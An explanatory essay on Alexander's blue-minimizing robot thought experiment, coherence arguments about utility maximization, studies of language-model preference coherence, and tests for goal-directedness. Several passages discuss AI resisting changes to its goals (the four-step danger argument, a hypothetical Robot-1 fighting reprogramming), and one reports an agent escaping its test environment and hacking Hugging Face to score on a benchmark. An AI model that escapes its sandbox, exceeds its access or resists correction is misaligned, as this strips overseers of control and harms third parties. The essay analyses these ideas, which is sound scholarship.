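# Scott Alexander's "The Blue-Minimizing Robot": Does Behavior Imply Goals?

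## The robot, its program and Alexander's conclusion

The blue-minimizing robot is a thought experiment about inferring a system's goals from its behavior. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist then writing as Yvain, published it on 4 July 2011 in a short post, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. He describes a machine that shoots at blue things, lets the reader conclude that its goal is to get rid of blue, and then argues that it has no goal.

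The post appeared on LessWrong, a group blog whose operators described it as "devoted to refining the art of human rationality" (banner above *Open Thread: February 2010, part 2*). Many of its readers were used to describing people in terms of decision theory, as agents who pursue their preferences more or less well, and Alexander was writing against that habit. Writers on AI later discussed the robot too, because many arguments about dangerous AI rest on the premise that a capable system will pursue goals.

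### The program

The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret. Its program is short, and everything that follows depends on there being nothing else in it:

1. Move forward a certain distance.
2. Sweep the camera across the scene.
3. During the sweep, average the red, green and blue values of the pixels in the picture.
4. Compare the blue value with a threshold.
5. If the blue value is over the threshold, stop, fire the laser at the part of the world that matches the blue area in the picture, and carry on. If not, carry on without firing.

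Suppose each color runs from 0 to 255 and the threshold for blue is 150 (Alexander gives no figures). A blue uniform that fills the picture might average 30 for red, 40 for green and 200 for blue, so the robot fires its laser. A gray box averages 120 on all three, so it doesn't fire. One commenter pointed out that a robot that checked only the blue component would also fire at white things, which are high in all three colors, and at fuchsia and teal ones. Alexander clearly meant a rule that picks out things that look blue, so his argument still holds. But someone who had only seen the robot among blue and gray objects couldn't tell which of the two rules it followed.

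A system's *policy* is the full rule for what it does in every situation it could meet. The robot's policy is the list above. Watchers can't see the policy, only a sample of the behavior it produces, in which the robot rolls about and zaps blue things but nothing else. Alexander offers two stories that would explain the sample. The robot might be a surgical robot that kills cancer cells marked with blue dye, or the Department of Homeland Security might have built it to fight terrorists who wear blue. In either case, the watcher will call it a blue-minimizer, a machine that exists to reduce the number of blue objects in the world. That description is reasonable because it is brief and lets the watcher correctly predict what will happen to the next blue chair.

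### A hologram, a lens and a mind in a side module

Alexander then puts the robot in a room with a gray hologram projector that projects the image of a blue object five meters in front of itself. When the camera passes over the projector, the blue value is low and the robot does not fire. When the camera reaches the hologram, the blue value jumps and the robot fires its laser, which passes through the image. The same thing happens each time the robot enters the room. A machine trying to reduce the amount of blue would shoot the projector instead.

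Alexander next imagines fitting the robot with a lens that inverts colors, so that blue things look yellow to its camera and yellow things look blue. A machine with the goal of minimizing blue would have a reason to stop anyone from fitting the lens. If that failed, it could correct for the lens by shooting at whatever looked yellow. The robot's program has no instructions for doing either. The robot doesn't resist the lens, though it would shoot at the person fitting it if they were wearing blue, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

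Readers supplied more cases in the comments. If the robot faced a blue-tinted mirror, it would shoot itself. If it fired at a blue goo that absorbs laser energy and grows, every shot would add to the blue in the world. One reader joked that blue aliens who thrive on laser energy would see the robot as an automatic baby feeder and wonder why anybody was confused about its purpose. The joke has a point, because calling the robot a "blue-minimizer" is partly a claim about what lasers do to their targets, and the program contains no information about that.

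In another variant, the robot has human-level intelligence "in some side module". The module cannot read the robot's source code and learns about the robot only by observing its behavior. It therefore draws the same conclusion as the outside watcher, and may decide that it is on a holy quest against blue. Even if the module learns exactly how hologram projectors work, the robot still zaps the hologram, because the program that fires the laser has not changed. If the robot is fitted with the lens, the module notices that the colors it sees are inverted and knows that it is shooting yellow objects. It may be horrified, and wonder why it can no longer work up the will to destroy blue ones.

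Alexander sends the unhappy robot to three advisers, who parody explanations familiar to LessWrong readers. Quirinus Quirrell, a Harry Potter villain whom LessWrong's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had reworked in his fan fiction, tells it that robots only care about status and power, and pretend to care about blue to impress allies. The economist Robin Hanson tells it that it contains several agents, one against blue and one against yellow, who might agree to take alternate days. Anna Salamon, who wrote on LessWrong about practical rationality, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and need special techniques to stay focused on their goals. Alexander grants that each adviser is partly right. But all three assume the robot has a goal, and he thinks the mistake came earlier, when people first called it a blue-minimizing robot.

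### The argument for "behavior-executor"

His verdict is that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and both terms need a definition. A *utility function* is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A *utility-maximizer* chooses the action whose expected utility is highest. For each action *a* it takes every outcome *o* that might follow, multiplies the utility of *o* by the probability of *o* given *a*, and adds up the products:

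EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the largest total. A *behavior-executor*, in Alexander's sense, follows fixed rules and does not choose actions for their results.

The hologram room shows how the robot differs from a utility-maximizer. Let the utility of an outcome be minus the number of blue things in view, and suppose the hologram is the only one. Shooting the hologram leaves it in place, so the utility is −1, the same as for doing nothing. Shooting the projector gives 0, so a utility-maximizer that understood projectors would do that. The robot just compares 200 with 150 and fires at the hologram. Yudkowsky likewise observed in the comments that the robot has no model of the world with which to predict the outcomes of its choices.

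The distinction depends on whether predicted results play any part in choosing an action, not on whether something merely runs code or really wants things. Like the robot, a chess program only executes instructions. But it fits the definition of a maximizer within the game, because its instructions are to go through the possible moves, estimate how good a position each would lead to, and play the best one.

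The obvious reply to the hologram is that the watcher got the goal slightly wrong. Maybe the robot's aim is to "minimize the color represented as blue within your current visual system", with an exception for holograms. Alexander calls this overfitting, the statistician's term for bending a curve until it passes through every point already measured, at the cost of predicting new ones badly. The exception for holograms went in only after the robot had shot a hologram. The mirror will need another exception, and so will the goo. Anyone who gets these exceptions right in advance is getting them from the program, and could have used the program directly. (One can always write down some utility function that fits a given behavior. Alexander's complaint is that doing so explains nothing about this robot.)

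Alexander agrees that the robot may have been built for a purpose. Homeland Security may have wanted to attack terrorists in blue uniforms who had no access to hologram projectors or inverting lenses. But that goal belonged to the department. Its programmers gave the robot a procedure that would serve the goal under the conditions they expected, and Alexander calls it "a confusion of levels" to credit the robot with the goal itself. This argument seems stronger than the charge of overfitting, because it also explains why the label "blue-minimizer" works as well as it does. The label reflects what the designers intended, so people who use it will predict the robot's behavior correctly in the situations the designers planned for.

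### Taste buds

The wording of Alexander's conclusion closely follows Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, which makes a similar claim about living things. Yudkowsky writes that fifty thousand years ago, human taste buds steered people towards sugar and fat, the scarcest and most critical foods. Calories are now plentiful in rich countries and often harmful, but taste buds have not changed. Ice cream has more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment, and people like it more because of that.

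Yudkowsky's principle comes from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whose statement of it opens LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*. They argue that natural selection cannot tailor an individual organism's behavior to a specific situation. It could only favor mechanisms that had worked on the whole in the past. The wiki adds that if taste buds worked to maximize fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

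In Alexander's story, the robot corresponds to the taste bud, a world of terrorists without projectors to the ancestral environment, and the hologram to ice cream. The analogy is imperfect because natural selection has no mind and so, unlike Homeland Security, had no goal. This makes the biological case more radical, since a system can look purposeful there without anyone ever having had the purpose.

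In the comments, Alexander named another influence, Richard Kennaway's LessWrong writing about control theory, the study of systems such as thermostats that hold some quantity steady. Kennaway had described how complex behavior can arise without internal representations. Alexander told him that this was not quite what had started the line of thought, but that it had made the idea "click".

### From the robot to people

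The robot post opens a series of sixteen posts, listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)*. LessWrong's own page for the series, also titled *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, describes its subject as models of the human mind that draw on psychology and neuroscience. Alexander starts with behaviorism, the school of psychology that explains behavior by stimulus, response and reward, because it was one of the earliest theories to treat people as behavior-executors. He then covers reinforcement in animals and humans, the difference between wanting and liking, self-deception and the limits of introspection. Towards the end he discusses eliminativism, the philosophical view that everyday notions such as belief and desire may not correspond to anything real in the brain. When a reader asked about the side module, he said that the robot was a metaphor for people.

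Alexander connects the robot to people in the tenth post, "To What Degree Do We Have Goals?" (15 July 2011). He asks why observers get the robot wrong, and answers with the example of the computer player in the strategy game *Civilization IV*. He had not seen its code, but imagined thousands or millions of lines that he could not fully understand, let alone work through by hand to find the next move. He could still predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wanted to win. He could expect it to attack an undefended city on the border, because conquering cities helps to win the game, and to use many pikemen against an army with too many mounted units.

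The same goes for Barack Obama, then president. Nobody can compute his next speech from the state of his synapses, but anyone can predict that he will do things that help him get re-elected, that he will eat and sleep, and that he will not drop a nuclear bomb on Toronto tomorrow. Alexander argues that people assume others have goals because they cannot trace the mechanism behind the behavior, and that the assumption usually works. It works even for the heart, since a doctor who cannot remember every reflex that governs it will rarely be far wrong in assuming that it does whatever helps it pump blood.

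He then suggests that people apply the same shortcut to themselves, and so repeat the side module's mistake. They watch their own conduct, infer a goal, and are baffled when the conduct does not serve it. He does not go so far as to say that people have no goals at all. The urge to eat a cookie while on a diet counts for him as a mere tendency, but a boy's wish to become an astronaut behaves, to some degree, like a genuine preference. (The test he uses to tell them apart needs its own discussion, as does the trouble all this makes for anyone who hopes to read human values off human behavior.)

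The *Civilization* example supports less than Alexander wants it to. It shows that someone can predict a system by assuming it has a goal, even without knowing how it works. It cannot show that the system contains no goal, because Alexander had not looked at the code. Some part of that code might compare possible moves by how much they improve the odds of winning, and that part would be a maximizer. There is no such doubt about the blue robot, because Alexander wrote its program himself and printed all of it. In this respect, people are much more like the *Civilization* computer player than the robot.

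### Is the side module anything like a human mind?

Alexander's step from the robot to people also depends on the side module, which readers immediately challenged. One asked whether the module could control the robot at all or could only watch and wonder, and another called it "an impotent spectator". The first reader thought that if the module could only watch, it made a weak metaphor, because often misjudging why we act is very different from our intelligence having no effect on what we do.

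Alexander accepted the description and defended it as a view about humans. He said he would argue that thoughts and words are a byproduct of the processes that determine behavior, and do not directly control it. He compared them to the status messages a program prints while it runs, such as "50% complete", rather than the code that does the work. On this view, hidden processes select a Subway sandwich based on its low calorie count, then produce the sentence "I should go to Subway tonight because it's low calorie" for use when a friend asks. A reader found this alien to his own experience. He could follow the choice as it happened, often without words. Shop names and logos came to mind, feelings attached to them, and the weights shifted until one option won.

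A commenter named endoself argued that someone whose motor cortex was replaced by this robot's program would conclude that they had lost control of their movements, not that they had begun to care only about blue. By the same reasoning, the module should conclude that the shooting is not its own doing.

Alexander predicted otherwise, and appealed to neurology. He wrote that when a surgeon stimulates the part of the motor cortex that moves the arm and asks the patient why it moved, the patient often says something like "I had an itch". Some patients with damage to the motor cortex cannot move an arm and say that they don't feel like it, or that the arm is not theirs. He took this as a sign that people infer their opinions partly from their own behavior.

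The evidence is more mixed than his reply suggests. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield reported that when he moved patients' hands with an electrode, they told him that he, not they, had done it. A reader made a similar point with the knee-jerk reflex, which nobody experiences as a choice. Even if every patient did invent a reason, that would show only that people can be wrong about why they moved on a particular occasion, not that their reasoning never causes their actions. One commenter suggested testing this more directly by having people repeat a statement many times and seeing whether their actions change, as football teams and religions assume they will. The commenter's impression was that this works up to a point, but not consistently.

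A reader argued that the robot looks like a simple blue-minimizer to an observer only as long as its intelligence module cannot communicate. If it had a loudspeaker, people nearby might hear something like the speech another commenter imagined, in which the module said that it had no control over its own body and that people in blue should take off the shirt or run.

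## Can any behavior be given a utility function?

Alexander concluded that the robot does not maximize utility. A decision theorist could reply that it does, as does every other machine, because there is a simple way to construct a utility function that any given policy maximizes. Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, based an argument on this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He asked whether an advanced AI's intelligence alone implies that it will pursue goals.

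### A point for every frame

Let *h* be the history so far, meaning everything that has happened up to this moment, and let *a* be a possible next action. The recipe is:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A utility function could give the robot one point for each camera frame in which it follows its program. Over 100 frames in a room full of blue chairs, the robot fires whenever its program requires and scores 100. It also scores 100 in a gray corridor, where it never fires, and in the hologram room, where it fires through the image over and over.

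The label "blue-minimizer" suggests a utility function equal to minus the number of blue things in view. Under that function, the same 100 frames in the hologram room add up to −100.

So Alexander and the theorist can both be right. Alexander was describing how the robot picks its actions, and no step of its program uses a utility function. The theorist only needs there to be some function that assigns the robot's actions the highest utility. Working out that function's values requires first running the robot's program to see what it does, so the function is useless for predicting what the robot will do in the next frame.

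The recipe also has a small bug. One reader, who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction, pointed out that an agent may score more by departing from the policy if that keeps it running. Suppose the robot meets a blue-tinted mirror in frame 40. It fires, destroys itself, and its score stops at 40. A machine that didn't fire would lose one point, then collect another 60, finishing with 99. Giving zero from the first departure onwards fixes this. The machine that didn't fire then finishes with 39, so shooting the mirror is optimal again.

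### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and the money pump

If every policy maximizes something, it may seem odd that anyone drew conclusions about AI from utility functions. One reason is a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. There are four axioms:

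- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to a coin flip between Y and Z.
- Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

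An agent whose preferences satisfy all four chooses as if it had assigned every outcome a numerical utility and always picked the lottery with the highest expected utility. Any agent that chooses this way also has preferences that satisfy all four.

Shah suggested reading the theorem as a result about short descriptions. A full record of which outcome an agent picks from each pair of 500 outcomes has 124,750 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking with 500 entries holds the same information. If they also satisfy the other axioms, 500 numbers determine the agent's choices between all of the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes.

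None of this explains why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Coherence arguments are meant to give a reason, by showing that an agent who breaks the axioms will accept losses by its own standards. The best known is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and a penny, then a banana for the cherry and a penny, then an apple for the banana and a penny. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with an apple again, three cents poorer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that this is a loss only if the agent wants what pennies buy. If it prefers any fruit to nothing and could have spent the money on fruit, it has given up fruit for no gain.

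This pump only works on agents that violate transitivity. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 LessWrong post, objects that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes no claim about losses. The theorem states when a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, and anyone who thinks that agents without such a function suffer losses has to argue for that separately. A commenter tried to do so for the completeness axiom, arguing that if an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap them in whichever direction the pump requires.

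Suppose an agent cannot rank a car against a boat, whether the car's tank is full or empty, but prefers a full tank to an empty one. It lets a trader swap its full car for the boat, then the boat for the empty car, and so loses a tank of fuel. But this pump seems to work only on an agent that ignores its own past, because an agent that remembered giving up the full car could refuse the second swap.

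### States and histories

Whether the agent in the fruit pump can have a utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. A world state is how the world is at one moment, and a history is the whole sequence of states and actions. If outcomes are states, the agent needs U(apple) > U(banana) > U(cherry) > U(apple), which no numbers satisfy. If outcomes are histories, keeping the apple and paying three cents to trade around the circle back to it are different outcomes, and an agent may prefer the second. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, compares this to paying to fly to Paris and then paying to fly home. The traveler has paid twice and is back where they began, but they wanted to spend a while in Paris.

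Shah's recipe relies on the same freedom. It computes the score from the history and the action, regardless of how many blue things are left.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who took up the question in February 2019, argued that defining utility over states, though it seems the natural choice, leaves out ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. You couldn't tell whether she succeeded from the state of the world at any single moment, since records can vanish or be false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't settle for playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest.

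Ngo also found that the test still fails with preferences over states if the only evidence is a record of what an agent did. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without contradicting itself. And the world never returns to exactly the same state. After three trades, the fruit agent is slightly older and remembers the trades. People ignore such differences, but no axiom requires an agent to. Ngo concluded that it was better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective.

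One reader proposed sorting histories into coarse groups. Two histories would count as the same outcome unless a process that shapes agents, such as a team of engineers improving a product, would treat them differently. No engineer cares which exact sequence of twitches a twitching robot goes through, so no utility function over these groups can single one sequence out. For the blue robot, the groups might record how many terrorists it stopped and how many bystanders it hit, so the frame-by-frame function would no longer qualify. This looks like the most promising repair. Ngo replied that the argument would then rely on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence adds little to those facts.

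### Does coherence make an AI pursue goals?

Shah was answering a four-step argument. Agents that break the axioms lose out by their own standards. An AI much smarter than people would notice any such flaw that people could notice, and would fix it if that was worth the trouble. So people should expect such an AI to look like an expected-utility maximizer. Expected-utility maximizers are dangerous because they will protect their utility functions from anyone who tries to change them.

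Shah thinks the danger in the last step comes from goal-directed systems, whose behavior in new situations we can predict by asking what would best bring about some outcome. He gives three examples of agents that aren't goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. By the recipe, all three maximize expected utility, and no trader can exploit them.

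They could even be intelligent. Shah imagines an agent that predicts the world superbly but doesn't use its predictions when it acts. Alexander's robot with the side module is such an agent, since the module may understand holograms perfectly while the laser still fires at them. Shah agrees that nobody would build one, but an argument that relies on this has to include it as a claim about engineers. He later added that an AI that could predict its universe perfectly wouldn't need probabilities, so the theorem would imply only that its preferences were transitive, and it would be strange if anyone could infer a catastrophe from that.

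Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed the post for LessWrong's retrospective on 2018. She accepted the core argument but doubted that Yudkowsky, whom Shah was criticizing, had made the mistake. She read him as claiming only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected-utility maximization is the right way to model it, and the recipe does not refute that. She also rejected the idea of doing without goal-directed AI. She thought protecting people from hostile AI would require long, sophisticated plans in the physical world, and that making such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah replied that if he had ever believed AI should do without goals, he no longer did.

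Another reviewer complained that readers had drawn too strong a conclusion. Even an *E. coli* bacterium searching for food has to use limited resources efficiently, and once someone specifies those resources, the coherence theorems yield predictions about it that could turn out false. Shah agreed with this too. He was objecting to arguments that specify nothing about an AI except that it is intelligent.

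Grace's reply is the most interesting because she accepts the recipe but still thinks coherence matters, since an argument can make some behavior more likely without ruling any out. In her example, an Assistant-Bot signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It then accepts an upgrade to $7 a week that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 weekly discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered, wasting $52 a year.

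An observer could always find a utility function that fits the bot's behavior, such as one in which it likes agreeing to things. But suppose its internal machinery really favors gym access, better memberships and money, and weighs them differently from one comparison to the next. Then the bot has a reason, by its own preferences, to change. Grace illustrates this with two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, a couple are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

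AI Impacts, the research project that published Grace's essay, lists four conditions for such a reason to change anything. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be worth bothering about, the prospect of loss must move the agent towards coherence, and the agent must be able to alter its own preferences. The blue robot fails the first condition because it has no preferences that could conflict. Its makers do have such preferences, and Homeland Security would presumably patch the program after the robot wasted time on a hologram. Grace regards pressure from an agent's makers as analogous. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices between gambles.

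Ngo objected that Grace never clearly defines internal preferences, and that her closest attempt relies on behavior. He compared utility to the health points of characters in games. Someone might prove theorems about health points within a game, but those theorems would be little help to a doctor designing an artificial liver. Shah and Grace ended up mostly agreeing that coherence may push a weakly goal-directed system towards being strongly goal-directed, and that it probably does nothing to a system without goals.

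The dispute resumed in the second half of 2026, when a commenter on Shah's post, apparently Yudkowsky, wrote that Shah's objection missed how the argument works in practice. He argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it achieves, gives low rewards to strategies that go in circles, so it would eliminate any preference for circular histories. He thought this explained "why Huggingface went through in practice". He presumably meant the July 2026 incident described in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). An agent powered by OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, to do well on a cybersecurity benchmark.

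Another commenter answered that the case for danger requires showing both that outcomes are what the AI cares about and that a very capable AI of that kind will do alarming things. Training on outcomes is a good way to support the first claim, and this commenter expected powerful AIs to care about almost nothing else. But this relies on a premise about how people train AI, which does not follow from the theorem.

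That answer seems right, though accepting it means granting most of what the objector cares about in practice. Training on outcomes also leaves a gap, because it can only remove behavior that scores badly during training. If Homeland Security had graded the blue robot on hitting terrorists in a world without hologram projectors, the robot would have earned full marks with its program unchanged.

### Measuring coherence in language models

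*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked whether language models merely parrot opinions or have values consistent enough to form a utility function. The team wrote out 500 outcomes and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

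P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If A's mean is one point above B's and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose A about 84 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that choices became more coherent as models became more capable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) notes that this coherence survived translation into seven languages, rewording, and unrelated text at the start of the prompt.

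Unlike Shah's recipe, this kind of fit can fail. The researchers fix the outcomes in advance, and a few numbers per outcome have to account for choices among up to 124,750 pairs. Circular answers would count against the fit. The questions can also be explicitly about states. One prompt, printed in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), reads "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and requires a reply of only "A" or "B".

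Such fits can predict choices well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas (religion, animals, countries and policy), then used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The 28 fits got 94.4 percent of these right on average, and the worst got 88.9 percent. This is real evidence that the models' choices are orderly, because a short list of numbers predicted the held-out choices. It is much weaker evidence that a model uses anything like that list when it answers, or that it would act to bring about the outcomes it prefers, and the paper's subtitle reports "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

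The remaining errors may not all be noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. The preferences of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, broke this condition on a set of moral dilemmas, and whole blocks of items did not fit a single ranking. Inconsistencies remained even when the researchers held the prompt and the order of the options fixed.

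The paper overstates the condition by treating it as one that every model of noisy utility must meet. Suppose B's utility stays close to 1 and C's close to 0, while A's averages 2 with a standard deviation of 10. B beats C nearly every time, but A beats C only about 58 percent of the time. Because a Thurstonian model with unequal noise can also break the condition, the blocks are better evidence against a single ranking than the violations alone.

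*LLMs Contain Multitudes* raises a different problem, which is that a model's preferences change with its deployment setting. A theorist could keep a single utility function by including the setting in the description of each outcome, but this repeats the move from states to histories, and each addition reduces what the function can predict.

Language models are less consistent when they estimate amounts of money than when they choose between two options. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge such things as how much a person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel. The answers departed widely and persistently from the best-fitting utility function. The models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results don't directly show whether they have coherent preferences of their own. But the results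 are a reason to doubt software that builds a utility function from such answers and acts on it for a user.

These studies all rely on models' answers to questions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead examined how models fail at tasks. They split errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes, and defined incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of model size differed between experiments, and the team thought scale alone was unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

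The measure was meant to help distinguish an AI that systematically pursues the wrong goal from one that behaves incoherently. The blue robot would score zero for incoherence in the hologram room, because it makes exactly the same mistake on every visit. Both a system with the wrong goal and one with a fixed rule and no goal should therefore score low.

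## Tests that separate a goal from a rule

Consistent behavior fits both a wrong goal and a fixed rule, so observers need a situation in which the two would lead to different actions. The argument about which situations count began in the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, when Richard Kennaway told Alexander that the robot did have a goal.

### A thermostat, a hacker and a cookie

Kennaway described the robot as a control theorist would. It controls the number of blue objects and its target is zero, so any that remain are an error, which it reduces by firing. For Kennaway, any system that works like this has the goal of keeping the error at zero, whether or not it knows about the goal or looks for better ways to reach it. He thought that describing the mechanism explains the goal but doesn't make it any less real, just as optics explains rainbows.

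Kennaway compared the robot with a room thermostat. Someone who takes the thermostat off the wall and varies the temperature at its sensor will see only a switch that opens and closes. On the wall, the same switch keeps the room at a steady temperature. Kennaway argued that the robot is likewise a control system because of its surroundings, in which shooting blue objects destroys them. A blue object that lasers can't harm merely defeats the controller. Asking whether it is then still a control system is like asking whether a table with a broken leg is still a table.

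Alexander answered that the robot's program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He was right, and one of Kennaway's own examples helps show why this matters. If someone puts a candle next to a thermostat's sensor, the sensor stays at the set temperature while the rest of the room gets cold. So the thermostat controls the reading at its sensor, and it controls the room's temperature only when the two match. By that reasoning, the robot's goal would be to have less blue in its camera picture, as another commenter suggested. Alexander replied that a robot with this goal would shoot its own camera once and then sit still. The commenter said that systems needn't pursue their goals efficiently. That is true, but we can predict very little from a goal if we allow any amount of inefficiency in pursuing it.

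Yudkowsky proposed a stricter standard. He wrote that the robot "doesn't seem to steer the universe any particular place, across changes of context". Another commenter explained that a system that steers varies its means with the circumstances while its end stays much the same, and it often prepares those means before it needs them. The robot's means stay the same when someone brings in a projector, but the result changes from a destroyed chair to an undamaged hologram.

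Alexander's own test was whether a system defends its goal. He imagined a "Robot-1" that really has the goal of killing terrorists. If a hacker tried to reprogram it to make automobiles, Robot-1 would do anything it could to stop him, because the change would leave more terrorists alive. The blue robot would not try to stop him. This also counts against the suggestion that the blue robot's goal is just to follow its program, since a robot with that goal should resist losing the program.

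Alexander later applied the same test to people. Suppose someone on a diet feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of them. They would feel no urge to press a red button that teleported a cookie from the store into their stomach, and they would happily press a green button that removed the urge. Timmy, a boy who wants to be an astronaut, would press a button that made him one, but he would avoid a button that removed the wish, because then he wouldn't become one. If someone distracted him and he missed the application deadline, he would be angry later. Alexander therefore counted only Timmy's wish as something like a preference.

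One reader objected to the part about anger. A machine that wanted only paperclips wouldn't get upset if a supernova destroyed some of its factories, so anger may just be a signal that people send to each other. The test with the buttons gives better evidence, but a system must know a lot to pass it. To resist the hacker, Robot-1 needs to know that hackers exist, that it has a program and that a different program would act differently. A chess program picks every move for its expected result, but it has none of this knowledge and wouldn't resist being rewritten in the middle of a game. So a system that defends its goal very probably has one, but it may also be possible to have a goal without defending it.

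Alexander eventually conceded that if Kennaway's definition was right, the robot did have goals, and his own thesis should be that they were not "context-independent and reflective". So the dispute was partly about the meaning of "goal" and partly about what the robot would do in unusual rooms, where the two men's labels led to different expectations.

### Two tic-tac-toe players

Shah's account centers on unusual situations. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, the companion to his essay on coherence, he describes two machines that play tic-tac-toe. One reads the rules and uses the minimax algorithm, which works through the possible continuations and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. The other uses a table that lists a move for every position. They play identically, so nobody could tell them apart by watching ordinary games.

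Suppose the winning rule is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, and a player has two marks in a row with the third square free. The minimax player works through the new game and avoids that square if it can. The player that follows the table fills it, because the table still lists the move that used to win. This is why Shah defines goal-directed systems by how they behave in new situations. He wanted to exclude goals like following a table, which one could attribute to the second of these players, though he admitted that he had no theory of how to do it.

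A reader suggested that somebody's goal must have gone into making the table. Shah agreed, but added that the goal need not be inside the resulting system. Alexander had said the same about Homeland Security. The blue robot is in effect a table with two entries, one for pictures that are blue enough and one for all others. The hologram and the lens correspond to the reversed rules.

The result depends on which change the tester makes. The table player would pass the reversed game if someone added a second table for it. But it would need another table for every further variant, while the minimax player needs only the new rule. Good play in one unfamiliar game is therefore weak evidence of a goal, much weaker than good play in many games that nobody prepared for.

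### When assuming a goal gives the best prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that people are justified in attributing a goal to something when this helps them predict it, even if they haven't settled what is inside the machine. He distinguished the physical stance, in which an observer predicts a system from its construction and the laws of physics, from the intentional stance, in which the observer treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and asks what such an agent would do. Alexander was using the intentional stance when he predicted the computer player in *Civilization*.

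Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, sort several cases this way. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while the claim that it wants to reach the ground leaves the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is "on the knife edge" because a rule about when to heat and a goal about the room's temperature are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead only reacts to the position, like the tic-tac-toe table. But a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, and "it wants to win" is short. By this standard, the intentional stance can suit a system that never compares the results of its moves.

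Ronny Fernandez, a LessWrong contributor, used the same idea to answer Shah. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he accepts that every behavior maximizes some utility function, but says the test is whether treating the system as a maximizer is the best way to predict it. A program could predict Shah's twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. A program that modeled the whole world and ranked the consequences of every possible twitch would be longer and predict no better, so the robot has no goal. Anyone who has read the blue robot's program would conclude the same about it, because the program is shorter than any account of lasers, blue objects and what lasers do to them.

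Shah replied that this proves too much if people use it to argue that AI is dangerous. For many of his relatives, the best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. His objection works against one of Fernandez's two versions of the test, which asks what is most convenient for a given observer. The other version compares the lengths of programs, so it doesn't depend on the observer. Its weakness is that the lengths depend on the programming language. Fernandez points out that switching languages changes the comparison by at most a fixed amount, but for something as simple as the blue robot, that amount could be larger than the whole program.

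Another reader doubted that the test would help with a new AI design. You have to work out what the AI would do before you can tell whether a maximizer is the best model of it, and by then you can check directly whether it would deceive people.

### Five visits to the hologram room

*Agents and Devices* also turns the two stances into a calculation. The watcher sees only what goes into a system and what comes out, and starts with even odds that it is a device, which follows a rule, or an agent, which pursues a goal. Bayes' rule then gives

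P(agent | behavior) = *M*(agent) / (*M*(agent) + *M*(device))

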